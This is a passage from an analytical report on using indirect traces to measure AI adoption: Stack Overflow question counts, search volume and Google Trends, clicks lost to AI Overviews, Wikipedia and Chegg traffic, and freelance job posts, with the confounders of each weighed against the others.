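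PPC Land mentions research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which were closed, got no response or received negative scores without explanation. A closed question stays in the count, but if it is later deleted, the share of questions that stay published falls. If the asker never comes back, the share of future questions brought to the site also falls. Both effects make AI's share of the decline look too large.

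Nobody has estimated how much closing questions lowered the count. The Pragmatic Engineer says that moderators became much faster at closing questions in 2014, yet annual totals stayed above two million for three more years. Either closing took a long time to discourage people, or growth in the number of programmers made up for the lost questions. Before ChatGPT, the count fell by at most about 15% a year from all causes, of which closing was only one.

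Closing questions may have reduced the count more once programmers had an alternative. Vincent Schmalbach, a freelance developer quoted in ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* (2026), used to visit Stack Overflow ten times a day. He says people kept using the site despite the closing of questions, until AI "killed" it. If resentment made people quicker to switch to a chatbot, the missing questions still represent real AI use, but substitution would probably be slower on a site that treats its users better.

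Stack Overflow relaxed its rules on 19 February, when it let all users join an experiment with opinion-based questions (Stack Overflow, 2026). If the published counts include these questions, the counts understate the loss.

### The archive and rival forums

Another explanation is that the site had already answered most common questions. jpluimers (2026), in *Stack Overflow's forum is dead thanks to AI*, adds that few new programming languages have become popular in the past decade, so people have run out of new basic questions to ask. The commenter billkarwin objected on hopeseekr's page that people should then be posting more duplicates, but the proportion of duplicates had risen too little to explain the collapse. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who finds the old answer through a search never posts the duplicate.

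Timing is a better objection, because an archive fills up gradually. That can explain a slow decline from 2018 but not a sudden one after November 2022. Han and colleagues found that the questions left on the site were harder, but this is less distinctive evidence for AI because a full archive would have the same effect, although probably more slowly.

Developers took some questions to people elsewhere. Gergely Orosz (2025), in *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?*, says that developers began joining programming groups on the chat services Discord and Telegram around 2020. Schmalbach now goes to GitHub Issues, where the developers of a piece of software discuss its problems. These moves lower the share of questions brought to Stack Overflow, which makes AI's share look larger than it is. The number of questions that moved is unknown and would be hard to measure because many chat groups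 are private.

*The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 217 users and interviewed 11, and found that people increasingly used AI for convenience but still took complex or ambiguous questions to online communities. The study recruited partly on Reddit and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, so it was likely to miss people who had abandoned such communities. It also cites Stack Overflow's layoffs of 28% of its staff as a sign that AI wasn't the only cause of the decline. Those layoffs came in October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release, so they don't show whether the decline had other causes.

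### The moderators' strike and search rankings

In May 2023 the company privately told its volunteer moderators to stop flagging AI-written posts, and in June they went on strike. Poleg's *New Stack Overflow questions per month* treats the strike as a break in the data. The strike's effect on the count is unclear because users who supported it may have stopped posting, but more questions would have stayed up with fewer people deleting them.

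Hopeseekr's counts show no obvious break during the strike. Questions fell by 4% in June 2023, 1% in July and 4% in August, when the strike ended, and then by 12% in September. The bigger drop that year came in April, a month after OpenAI released its more capable GPT-4 model. Questions fell by 21% from March to April, compared with 7% between the same months of 2022. The strike may have done more harm over a longer period. *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On* draws on 2,070 messages and 14 interviews to conclude that years of deteriorating governance had weakened the community's loyalty and that AI was only the final trigger.

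Most visitors reach Stack Overflow through Google, so a lower ranking in its results means fewer visitors and fewer questions. Stack Overflow told Gergely Orosz in August 2023 that its traffic from search engines had fallen by 14% in a year (*Are reports of StackOverflow's fall greatly exaggerated?*). Questions fell by 46% over roughly the same year. Even if ranking changes caused the whole 14% drop, and people arriving from searches were as likely as anyone else to ask questions, this would explain less than a third of the fall in questions. The true contribution was probably smaller, because people who ask a chatbot instead of searching also reduce search traffic.

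### How a small loss can empty a site

The causes described so far act separately from AI, but feedback between askers and answerers amplifies any departures AI causes, because when people in one group leave, more of the other group leave too. Orosz describes a second feedback loop, in which fewer new answers leave the archive dated, Google sends fewer visitors, and fewer people ask questions.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose every 1% fall in questions drives away enough answerers to reduce questions by a further *f*%. With *f* at 0.5, an initial loss of 10% leads to another 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, until the site has lost about 20%. For losses of any size, if *f* is below 1 and nothing else changes:

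**fraction of questions remaining = (1 − share taken to AI)^(1/(1 − *f*))**

| Strength of the loop (*f*) | Questions left if AI takes half | AI share that would produce the actual fall since November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 91% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 61% |
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 38% |

If the feedback loop was strong, chatbots could have emptied Stack Overflow by taking well under half of its questions. If *f* reached 1, any lasting loss of questions, however small, would eventually empty the site.

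There is no good estimate of *f*, and the evidence is mixed. *The Size Conundrum* (Zheng and Sundaram, 2017) modelled Stack Exchange sites as markets and found that the number of answers depends on the number of questions and participants, as the loop requires. But it also found that on many sites a smaller share of questions had an accepted answer when there were more participants. A shrinking site might therefore serve its remaining askers better, at least for a while.

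That may describe Stack Overflow in 2023. Billkarwin recalls that the site at its peak got 100 to 200 new questions a day for each person who answered regularly. According to jpluimers, answers per question had fallen below one by about 2020. Volunteers with such a backlog still had plenty to answer after losing a third of the questions. The loop was probably weak then and became stronger later, when whole topics had little activity. If so, the early fall is a better guide to AI's direct share than the later, much larger one.

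### The viral traffic chart of 2023

In the summer of 2023, a chart spread on social media that appeared to show Stack Overflow's traffic had halved. The machine learning engineer Ayhan Fuat Çelik had made it from statistics that the site shares with users who have more than 25,000 reputation points. Orosz reports that the fall was 35% after allowing for a change in Google Analytics, the service that counted the visits.

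Stack Overflow (2023) replied that both figures were wrong and that traffic was about 5% lower than in 2022. In May 2022 the company had reclassified its Google Analytics cookie, a small file that lets the service recognise a browser. This lowered the recorded number of visitors even if just as many people came. In September 2022 the company moved to a new version of Google Analytics with different privacy settings, but it didn't update the statistics page. Both changes happened shortly before ChatGPT's release, so anyone comparing traffic before and after the release would have mistaken some uncounted visits for visits lost to AI.

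Outsiders can't check the 5% figure, and the company had an interest in reporting a small decline. It did acknowledge that traffic fell about 14% in April 2023, which it attributed to developers trying GPT-4. The cookie change doesn't affect the question count, which comes from the site's own database. People posted 34% fewer questions in the first seven months of 2023 than in the same months of 2022. If the company's traffic figure is right, the site was losing readers far more slowly than it was losing people who ask questions.

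### Why the same month has several counts

Question counts for past months keep changing. The table compares hopeseekr's query from January 2025 with the later queries that PPC Land and KIberblick reported.

| Month | January 2025 query | August 2026 query | October 2026 query |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 203,607 | 207,204 | 207,169 |
| December 2024 | 25,566 | 17,938 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | | 3,314 | 4,166 |
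| June 2026 | | 1,076 | 1,705 |
| July 2026 | | 1,442 | 1,175 |

Stack Overflow's question count for a past year can fall because the standard query leaves out deleted questions. According to Meta Server Fault, a discussion site for users of a sister forum, the automatic script that deletes the most questions runs 365 days after posting. Between January 2025 and August 2026, as questions from 2024 passed the one-year mark, the total for that year shrank by 24%, from about 525,000 to 399,000. The total for 2023, whose questions had already passed that mark, hardly changed.

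This can distort comparisons between years. Hopeseekr calculated that questions fell by 40% between December 2023 and December 2024, but the script had already removed many of the older questions and none of the newer ones. Once the script had processed both months, the fall was 58%.

PPC Land argues that older months have had longer to lose questions, so the true decline since 2014 must be steeper than it looks. That would follow if users and scripts had always deleted questions at the same rate, but the recent rate is very high. In *Stack Overflow's forum is dead thanks to AI*, Oh gives 6,866 questions for December 2025, and jpluimers points out that this series includes deleted ones. By August 2026 only 3,314 were still in the standard count, so more than half had gone within eight months. Without the equivalent figure for 2014, we can't tell which period lost the larger share. The query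 that jpluimers published avoids this problem by counting deleted questions too.

Deletion can't explain the increases. Between the August and October queries, the count for December 2025 rose by 852 and the count for June 2026 by 629. The count for March 2014 rose by about 3,600 between January 2025 and August 2026. A past month's total can rise only if questions appear in the table after the month has ended, and neither PPC Land nor KIberblick explains how that happened. The discrepancy is under 2% for 2014 but 58% for June 2026, so small changes in recent months mean very little.

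Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* (2026) reported in early January 2026 that monthly volume had fallen to about 300. PPC Land later gave 2,910 for that January, so the lower figure probably covered only the first few days of the month.

### A measure with nothing left to lose

After a count has fallen by 99%, only 1% of its original level remains. If the share of questions going to AI rose from 99% to 99.5%, and nothing else changed, Stack Overflow's monthly count would fall by about 550 questions. The unexplained revision to the June 2026 count was larger than that.

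AI use can keep growing after the Stack Overflow count has little room left to fall. A programmer who already takes every question to a chatbot might start using it ten times as often, or hand it whole projects, without lowering the count any further. The count was informative about growth in AI use in 2023 and 2024, when the site still received tens of thousands of questions a month, but we can learn almost nothing from it about growth in 2026.

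Percentage changes can mislead when the count is already low. The count fell by 77% between December 2025 and September 2026, but that loss of 3,200 questions is only 3% of the November 2022 level. Extrapolating from percentage changes is also unreliable. In July 2025 a commenter on hopeseekr's page calculated that activity was halving every 2.2 months. At that rate about 80 questions would have appeared in September 2026, a twelfth of the actual number. In KIberblick's figures, the count has levelled off at around 1,000 a month since August, though programmers may still be finding new uses for AI.

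### The company's reply

On 29 October 2026, Stack Overflow's senior vice-president of community responded to the latest reports of the site's death. According to the text quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), these reports mistake a change in how people find knowledge for the disappearance of that knowledge and the company. The public site is only one part of the business, and developers also use it to check answers from AI.

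The company is right about revenue, which Oh reports has roughly doubled since ChatGPT's release, to $115 million a year, while the annual loss has shrunk from $84 million to $22 million. Most of the money now comes from products for businesses, such as an internal question-and-answer service with an AI add-on. It also licenses its archive to AI developers. An investor would therefore learn little from the question count. But revenue from AI products doesn't show that programmers are still asking each other questions.

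There is less evidence on readership. The quoted reply contains no figures for visits. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow traffic collapses as AI tools reshape how developers code* reports that 84.2% of respondents to the site's 2025 developer survey used Stack Overflow. But the survey mainly reaches people who still use the site, and it counts someone who visits once a year as a user. In the 2026 survey, 64% said they visited less often for simple questions, which supports the idea of substitution but doesn't show how many visits the site lost.

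The reply also says that developers report asking more advanced questions. They may be doing so elsewhere, but they are posting fewer on Stack Overflow. Applying Han and colleagues' difficulty shares to the monthly counts gives about 16,000 advanced questions in November 2022 and 2,200 in December 2025, a fall of 86%. Advanced questions make up a larger share of the total only because basic ones have fallen faster.

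## Search volume and visits to reference sites

Stack Overflow mainly served programmers, but almost everyone online uses a search engine, so a fall in searching could reveal AI use across a whole population. Search data contains three signals that are easy to confuse. People may search more often for the names of AI products, which shows interest in them. They may search less for things a chatbot can tell them, which is a sign that chatbots are replacing search. Or they may search as often as before but click on fewer results, often because the search engine's own AI has already answered the question. A website's visitor count can't distinguish the last two, because it falls whether people stop searching or stop clicking.

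### How Google Trends works

Google doesn't publish a regular count of searches, so analysts often use Google Trends, a free tool that shows how popular a search topic is over time. Some researchers use search interest in ChatGPT to explain falls in freelance jobs.

The tool reports an index, which Google calculates from a sample of searches. It divides the searches for a topic by all searches in the same place and period, then scales the results from 0 to 100. As a training page from the Google News Initiative explains, the highest point on the graph is always 100. In other words:

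**index = 100 × share of searches in this period ÷ highest share in any period shown**

An index like this can fall while searches rise. The table shows how the graph for a hypothetical topic would look after two years and after three.

| | Searches for the topic | All searches | Share | Index after two years | Index after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 million | 0.10% | 100 | 83 |
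| Year 2 | 1,200,000 | 1,500 million | 0.08% | 80 | 67 |
| Year 3 | 900,000 | 750 million | 0.12% | | 100 |

Between the first two years, searches for the topic rise by 20% but the index falls by 20%, because searches for everything else grow faster. In the third year, the topic gets its fewest searches but its highest index score. This new peak also lowers the scores for both earlier years, although the number of searches in those years has not changed.

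Search data reported as a share of all searches poses a particular problem for measuring substitution, because AI can change the total. If people move half of their general questions from search engines to chatbots, the share of searches for shop names and weather forecasts rises, even if the number of those searches stays the same.

Google also filters the data. Rare terms appear as zero. Google excludes repeated searches by one person within a short time, as well as searches that its own AI features run in the background. It keeps some automated searches, because removing them would show spammers which ones it had detected. Google warns that the tool is "not a perfect mirror of search activity".

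Even an accurate count of searches for "ChatGPT" would be a poor measure of adoption. Some people search for the name because they saw it in the news, and others because that is how they reach the site. Someone who uses the app every day may never search for it. Searches could therefore peak and decline while the number of users keeps growing.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, is the standard cautionary example of using searches to measure something else. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the share of doctor's visits that are for flu-like illness after a delay of a week or two. Google's engineers compared 50 million common search queries with the CDC's past figures and kept the 45 that together matched them best. This let them estimate current flu levels from current searches.

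At the peak of the 2012–13 flu season, the Google Flu Trends estimate was about twice the CDC's figure. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. A simple projection from the CDC's three-week-old data would have been more accurate.

They gave two main reasons. The first was that, with 50 million candidate queries and only 1,152 data points to match, many queries fitted by coincidence. Searches about high-school basketball, for example, rise in winter just as flu does. The second was that Google had kept changing its search engine, partly by suggesting related searches, which probably led people to make more health searches even though they were no sicker. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

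The same could happen to any formula that estimates AI use from searches. It might fit well in the year an analyst builds it, then fail when Google redesigns its results page or people find new reasons to search. People noticed the flu error because the CDC kept counting patients. An analyst would need a similarly independent count of AI use to notice that the formula had stopped working.

### Have people stopped searching?

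In February 2024 the research firm Gartner (2024) predicted that "traditional search engine volume will drop 25%" by 2026 because of chatbots and other virtual agents. Search Engine Journal objected that this assumed search engines would not change, and argued that AI answers cost too much to replace ordinary search. The first objection was sound, because Google soon built AI into its results, but the second now looks weak.

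The best-known evidence for a fall in search volume came from Apple. In May 2025 Eddy Cue, Apple's head of services, testified in the US government's antitrust case against Google that searches in Safari, the iPhone's built-in browser, had fallen in April for the first time in 22 years. He attributed this to AI. Google replied the same day that its total queries were still growing, including those from Apple devices.

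Both statements can be true, because someone who switches from Safari to Google's own iPhone app lowers Apple's count but not Google's. Neither company published numbers, and both had reasons to present the facts as they did. The court was considering whether to restrict the payments Google makes to Apple to be Safari's default search engine, which were worth about $20 billion in 2022. Evidence that Google had new competitors could help Apple protect that income, while Google needed to reassure its shareholders.

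Google's other statements also point to growth. In March 2025 it reported more than 5 trillion searches a year. In February 2026 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said people had used Search more in the last quarter of 2025 than ever before. By Google's account, Gartner was wrong, but Pichai was describing usage, which is vaguer than a number of queries and may include conversations with Google's own AI. Gartner probably would not have counted those as traditional search.

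*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) cites a newer figure from OpenAI, which reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's. OpenAI counted only requests for which ChatGPT searched the web, and the source of the Google figure is unclear. If each of those requests had replaced a Google search, Google's volume would be a sixth, or 17%, lower than it would otherwise have been. The loss from these requests is presumably smaller, since people would never have typed some of them into Google. But ChatGPT also answers many questions without searching the web, and some of those would once have been Google searches.

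A loss of 17% would also be compatible with Google's claim of growth. If searches would have grown by 30% without chatbots, a 17% loss would still leave them 8% higher than at the start. Gartner's forecast of a fall in the actual number of searches could therefore be wrong even if chatbots replaced many searches, because substitution is measured against the number there would have been without chatbots.

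### Following the same people before and after

Unlike totals, browsing panels record the same people week after week, so they can show whether the people who took up chatbots are the ones who search less. Three studies use Comscore's panel, which tracks desktop browsing in the United States. Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, followed people who started using chatbots in ChatGPT's first year. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, studied people who started between August 2023 and January 2024. Shi and colleagues used data from October 2024 to July 2025.

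All of these papers date adoption from the first of three consecutive weeks in which someone used a chatbot. They then compare each new user's searches with those of people who started later. This form of difference-in-differences avoids comparing chatbot users with people who never take up new technology.

| Study | New chatbot users | Searches just after adoption | Searches later |
|---|---|---|---|
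| Padilla and colleagues | 2,041 | Up 56% (weeks 0–2) | Down 22% (weeks 20–47) |
| Gholami and colleagues | 4,394 | Up briefly | Declining, but too noisy to measure (to week 12) |
| Shi and colleagues | 1,008 | Up 25% (weeks 0–3) | Down 39% (weeks 20–30) |

Searches rose at first in all three studies. Part of the rise comes from the definition of an adopter, which requires people to be at their computers for three weeks in a row and so tends to select busy weeks. People may also try a chatbot when they start a new job or project that would make them search more anyway.

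Gholami and colleagues concluded that chatbots can complement search rather than replace it. Besides the initial rise, they found that people made about 6.6 more searches in weeks with one chatbot visit than in weeks with none. They don't treat this as a causal effect, since someone researching a holiday will use both tools more that week. They also followed people for only 12 weeks after adoption, while Padilla and colleagues found no clear change until about week 20, so the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Padilla and colleagues interpret the delay as the time people needed to learn what chatbots were good for.

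The size of the later fall is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 43% in the study by Padilla and colleagues, and from 13% to 65% in the one by Shi and colleagues. These ranges overlap too much to show whether substitution grew between 2023 and 2025. Someone who moved their searches from a computer to a phone would also appear to be searching less.

#### Which searches fell

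Padilla and colleagues report that searches containing a question word such as "how" or "why" fell significantly, while searches consisting only of a website's name did not. This is what we would expect if chatbots caused the decline, because chatbots in 2023 could answer questions but rarely provided links, so they were little use for finding particular websites.

Their estimates support this less strongly than it seems. Question searches fell by 33% of their earlier average and searches for a website's name by 30%. The 30% fall isn't statistically significant, mainly because people made fewer than one such search a week, which makes the estimate noisy. Short searches fell by 29% and long ones by 37%. A similar fall in every kind of search could also mean that these people were using their computers less.

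Padilla and colleagues tried to rule this out by checking visits to email, shopping and news sites, which chatbots shouldn't affect. They found no significant change, but the estimate for weeks 20 to 47 was a fall larger than the average number of visits before adoption, with an even larger margin of error. That is too imprecise to show that general activity held steady. The estimate for total browsing is more reassuring because it was close to zero, although its margin of error was about 25% in either direction.

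#### A change that users didn't choose

People choose when to start using a chatbot, and whatever prompts them to start may also change how much they search. Shi and colleagues therefore used a change that users hadn't chosen. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI extended ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. They compared 945 households that had already been using ChatGPT without an account with 429 that had used Google's chatbot, Gemini, but not ChatGPT.

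The households that gained the feature used ChatGPT slightly more, but the estimated average change in their use of search engines was 0.00 searches a week, with a margin of error of about 3.7. This result depended on the choice of comparison group. An earlier version of the work compared households that gained access with households that had never used ChatGPT or Claude, and it found a 9.4% fall in searches that grew to 17% after 20 weeks, Search Engine Journal reported.

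In the current version, Shi and colleagues do find a fall of 36%, or 3.7 searches a week, among households that had searched relatively little before. They suggest that these households used search engines more for tasks a chatbot can do, such as calculations, and less for reaching social media. But the same households had only 0.11 more ChatGPT sessions a week than expected. If those extra sessions caused the whole fall, each one replaced about 34 searches. Some of the fall may have come from existing sessions, if web search in ChatGPT made them more useful. Even so, the fall seems too large for such a small change in ChatGPT use.

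The panels are therefore decent evidence that people who take up chatbots eventually search less, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how much less. Two studies of different years found the fall, as one would expect if chatbots replace some searches. It came sooner in the later study, by Shi and colleagues, in which searches were already down 16% in weeks 4 to 19. Most of that early fall was among households that took up ChatGPT after its web search opened to everyone.

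### Fewer clicks from the same searches

UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that as many as 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a public website. Such figures, which publishers often cite as evidence of harm from AI, also include searches where the results page already showed the weather or a phone number, and searches where people decided to rephrase the query.

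Since 2024 Google has also placed AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above the ordinary results for many searches. The Pew Research Center estimated their effect by observing 900 Americans for a month in 2025. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI Overview* (2026) reports that people clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and on 15% of visits to pages without one.

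This comparison has two weaknesses. Google chooses which searches get a summary, and those searches may have attracted fewer clicks even without one. The researchers also collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, after the participants had searched, so some pages may have gained or lost a summary in the meantime.

Comparing searches in other ways can reverse the result. Gholami and colleagues found that people visited an average of 17.2 websites in browsing sessions where a summary appeared and 12.1 in sessions without one. They point out that Google tends to show summaries for complicated queries, which lead people to visit more sites anyway.

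#### The randomised experiment

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) avoided these problems by choosing at random who would see the summaries. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and had them keep a browser extension installed for two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 people. For another 374, it removed the summaries and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style version of search.

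Over 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure, so the missing summaries are unlikely to have made people behave unnaturally. The extension also recorded which searches would have produced a summary, so the researchers could compare similar searches across groups.

About 41% of searches triggered a summary. In the revised results that PPC Land describes, people made 0.37 clicks to outside websites per search when they saw the summary and 0.62 when the extension hid it. Agarwal's *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (2026) reports a 39.8% reduction. Of these searches, 73% ended without an outside click when the summary was shown and 54% when it was hidden, so more than half would have ended that way anyway.

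For searches that didn't trigger a summary, clicks were nearly the same in both groups, as expected. The whole effect came from summaries at the very top of the page, and those lower down made no measurable difference. Agarwal and Sen add in ProMarket that links inside the summaries produced only about 8% of all clicks, so they offset little of the loss.

The effect is smaller when averaged over all searches, including those that don't produce a summary. In the April draft, people made 0.52 outside clicks per search with summaries switched on and 0.64 with them hidden, a reduction of 19%. This figure is more useful for a website that receives visitors from every kind of search.

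Google's head of search, Liz Reid, wrote in August 2025 that the total number of clicks to websites was "relatively stable", according to UCLA Anderson Review. That could be consistent with the experiment, because a 19% fall in clicks per search leaves the total unchanged if people make 23% more searches. Agarwal and Sen found no significant difference in how often the two groups searched, which suggests that any such growth would have a cause other than the summaries, but their estimate is too imprecise to be sure. People without summaries made five fewer searches over the two weeks, out of an average of 98, with a margin of error of 17.

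The experiment lasted only two weeks, and people may take longer than that to change how they search. The new chatbot users whom Padilla and colleagues followed took about five months. The experiment also covered only desktop users recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Within those limits, it provides the most convincing causal estimate of any trace discussed so far. But it estimates the effect of a change Google made to its own page. Participants clicked less without having decided to use AI, and most didn't notice that anything had changed.

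### Wikipedia's missing readers

In 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that the site's human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. It attributed the fall to generative AI and social media. The figure depends on how the foundation tells people and machines apart.

NDTV reports that around May 2025 the foundation noticed unusually heavy traffic, mostly from Brazil, that looked human. Much of it turned out to come from bots built to avoid detection. The foundation improved its filter and applied it to its data for March to August, according to Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise*. The 8% fall appeared in the corrected data. As with Stack Overflow's disputed traffic chart, the counting method changed while analysts were looking for the effect of AI, although this change made the count more accurate.

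The correction may have created a smaller problem. If the 2024 figures still depend on the old filter, they may include bots that the new one would have caught. If such bots made 3% of the "human" views in 2024, the real fall would be about 5%. Bots are common enough for this to matter, since Wikimedia attributes 35% of page views to them. A filter that missed one in ten of those views would inflate the human count by about 5%.

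Even if the 8% fall in Wikipedia's views is right, it is weak evidence that readers switched to chatbots, because AI Overviews alone could have caused it. Industry reports quoted in Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) estimate that 70–80% of Wikipedia's traffic comes from search engines. If all the missing views were visits from search, those visits fell by about 11%. Pew found AI summaries on 18% of searches in 2025, and if each one cut clicks by 40%, visits from search would fall by 7%. The 2026 experiment found an overall reduction of 19%. This calculation is rough because the figures are American and Wikipedia's readers are worldwide.

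To isolate the effect of Google's AI summaries, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in other languages, whose readers were presumably unaffected when Google introduced the summaries in the United States. They found that the summaries reduced traffic. Their estimate probably understates how much a summary reduces visits from a search that shows one, because many English-language searches didn't. Agarwal and Sen object that the comparison can't rule out other events that changed only English-language traffic at the same time.

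Padilla and colleagues cite a study by Lyu and colleagues of popular, newly created Wikipedia articles. After ChatGPT's release, articles similar to what ChatGPT could produce lost more views and edits than the others. This is evidence of some substitution on those articles, but it doesn't show how many readers the whole site lost. The comparison articles may have lost readers too.

Padilla and colleagues found no significant effect on Wikipedia visits among people who took up chatbots. They suggest that readers still wanted an authoritative source because chatbots in 2023 often invented facts. Their estimate is too imprecise to give that explanation much support, since the 95% interval runs from an 88% fall in visits to a 72% rise. They also estimate that visits to Stack Overflow fell by 69% among the 287 people who had used it regularly enough to study. That result is significant only at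 the 10% level, but it is more direct evidence of programmers leaving than the survey comparison by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues.

### Chegg's missing subscribers

Chegg sells students subscriptions to homework help, including worked answers to textbook problems. In its quarterly results, it reported 5.1 million subscribers in early 2023 and 3.2 million in early 2025, a fall of 37%. The number of subscriptions is closer to a count of people than the number of questions or searches, because it falls only when people stop paying or don't sign up.

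Chegg's own explanation for its difficulties changed over time. In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, it blamed disappointing results on low college enrolment, partly because students could find well-paid jobs instead. In May 2023 its chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, said that ChatGPT was reducing the number of new customers, and the share price almost halved in a day. In February 2025 Chegg sued Google, alleging that AI Overviews used its content and kept students from visiting its site. In October 2025 it cut 45% of its staff and blamed both AI and reduced traffic from Google.

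Only the loss of students to chatbots is evidence of AI adoption. Enrolment is a confounder, and AI Overviews reduce clicks whether or not students choose to use AI. Chegg hasn't published a breakdown that separates the three, and its lawsuit gives it a reason to emphasise Google's part. The timing suggests that chatbots mattered early, since Google didn't introduce AI Overviews widely until May 2024.

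The panel data on education sites is of limited use. Padilla and colleagues estimate that new chatbot users made 124 fewer page requests a week to online learning platforms, but these people had averaged only 56 a week before adoption. The estimate can be right only if their use would otherwise have more than doubled. That might happen at the start of a school year, but a few very heavy users could also have distorted the result.

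### From lost searches to a number of adopters

Of the three signals, only a fall in searches can support an estimate of adoption, and it needs help from the panels. If people who don't use chatbots search as much as before, then:

**fall in total searches = adopters' share of searches × average fall per adopter**

Google doesn't publish the data needed to calculate how much AI has reduced total searches, but suppose the reduction were 5%. If each adopter searches 39% less, as Shi and colleagues estimate, adopters would account for 13% of the searches people would have made without AI. The confidence interval for the 39% estimate runs from 13% to 65%, so the share could be anywhere from 8% to 38%. This share of searches would overstate the share of people who have adopted AI if adopters searched more than others to begin with.

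The same arithmetic helps to explain why Gartner's forecast was so hard to meet. If adopters search 39% less, total searches would fall by 25% only once adopters accounted for 64% of them, assuming no growth in searching for other reasons.

Search interest in AI products can help date a surge of curiosity, but there is no comparable formula for converting it into a number of users. Lost clicks are even less useful for estimating users. If an analyst counted everyone who sees an AI Overview as an AI user, they would still need to know how many people see one, and lost clicks don't show that.

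A browsing panel records who visits a chatbot, so an analyst who has one doesn't need to infer adoption from a drop in searches. In the data that Shi and colleagues used, the share of active desktop households visiting ChatGPT in a month rose from 4.6% in October 2024 to a peak of about 7.9%, while the share using Google stayed near 49%.

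## Job posts and earnings on freelance platforms

On platforms such as Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer.com, a client describes a task, lists the skills it needs and sets a budget, and freelancers around the world bid for it. When clients post fewer jobs because AI does the work, freelancers lose income, so a fall in job posts reflects economic impact more directly than a fall in questions or searches.

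Freelance markets might react to AI before the rest of the labour market because the jobs are small and easy to stop buying. A shop that pays a freelancer for each batch of product descriptions can give the next batch to a chatbot without notice or severance, whereas replacing a staff copywriter would mean dismissing someone who also answers emails and attends meetings. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* explains that, because ordinary jobs bundle tasks, early AI use might not show up in employment statistics. Platforms also date and categorise every post, so researchers can track demand for a skill week by week. But because freelance jobs are easier to cut than staff jobs, they are a poor guide to how fast other employers will react.

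### Fewer posts for writing and coding

In *Who is AI replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) studied about 1.39 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large, unnamed freelance platform. They used an algorithm to group the posts by the skills that clients tended to request together, then compared three "automation-prone" groups (writing, software development and engineering) with three "manual-intensive" ones (data entry, audio services and video services).

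In the eight months after ChatGPT's release, job posts for automation-prone work fell by 21% relative to posts for manual-intensive work. The drop was 30% for writing, 21% for software and 10% for engineering, although the engineering figure isn't statistically significant. Posts for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17% after image generators became publicly available in July 2022. Posts fell more for the types of work that people more often searched for together with "ChatGPT", though such searches reflect curiosity as well as use.

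The standard error of the estimated 21% fall implies a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 33%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the comparison involves only six groups of jobs. Two alternative versions of difference-in-differences give a fall of 16%.

The estimate also depends heavily on the comparison groups. The table converts the average log counts from the 2024 working paper by Demirci and colleagues into approximate percentage changes after ChatGPT's release.

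| Group of jobs | Type | Change in typical weekly posts |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Automation-prone | −39% |
| Software, app and web development | Automation-prone | −30% |
| Engineering | Automation-prone | −21% |
| Data entry | Manual-intensive | −21% |
| Video services | Manual-intensive | −7% |
| Audio services | Manual-intensive | −7% |

Demand fell in every group, and by as much in data entry as in engineering. The estimated effect would be about 25% if audio and video services were the only comparison, and about 12% if data entry were.

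Data entry is an odd comparison because much of it is moving text and figures into spreadsheets, which AI can help with. If AI caused its decline, the 21% estimate is too low. But if data entry fell because small businesses were cutting costs, they may have cut back on writing and software too, and the 25% estimate based on audio and video would be too high. The method also weights each group equally, so audio services, with about 1% of posts, affect the result as much as software, with about a third.

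### The same relative fall in growing and shrinking markets

A relative fall of 21% can occur whether or not the market as a whole is shrinking. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 posts a month, 400 of them for work that AI can do. The table shows two ways the market could change.

| | Before | Growing market | Shrinking market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other work | 600 | 780 (+30%) | 528 (−12%) |
| Work AI can do | 400 | 411 (+3%) | 278 (−30%) |
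| All posts | 1,000 | 1,191 (+19%) | 806 (−19%) |

In both markets, there are 21% fewer posts for work AI can do than if demand for it had changed at the same rate as demand for other work. In the growing market, freelancers who do that work still have slightly more posts to bid on than before.

The data that Demirci and colleagues used resemble the shrinking market. Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, found a similar relative fall in a growing one. They sorted more than 3 million posts from January 2021 to September 2023 into 116 clusters of skills. With the help of OpenAI's GPT-4o model, they then gave each cluster one of three labels:

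- **Substitutable** (12 clusters): someone without expertise could use a chatbot to do the work about as well as an expert.
- **Complementary** (59 clusters): only an expert could do the work well, but a chatbot would at least halve the time it took.
- **Unaffected** (45 clusters): a chatbot would be of limited help.

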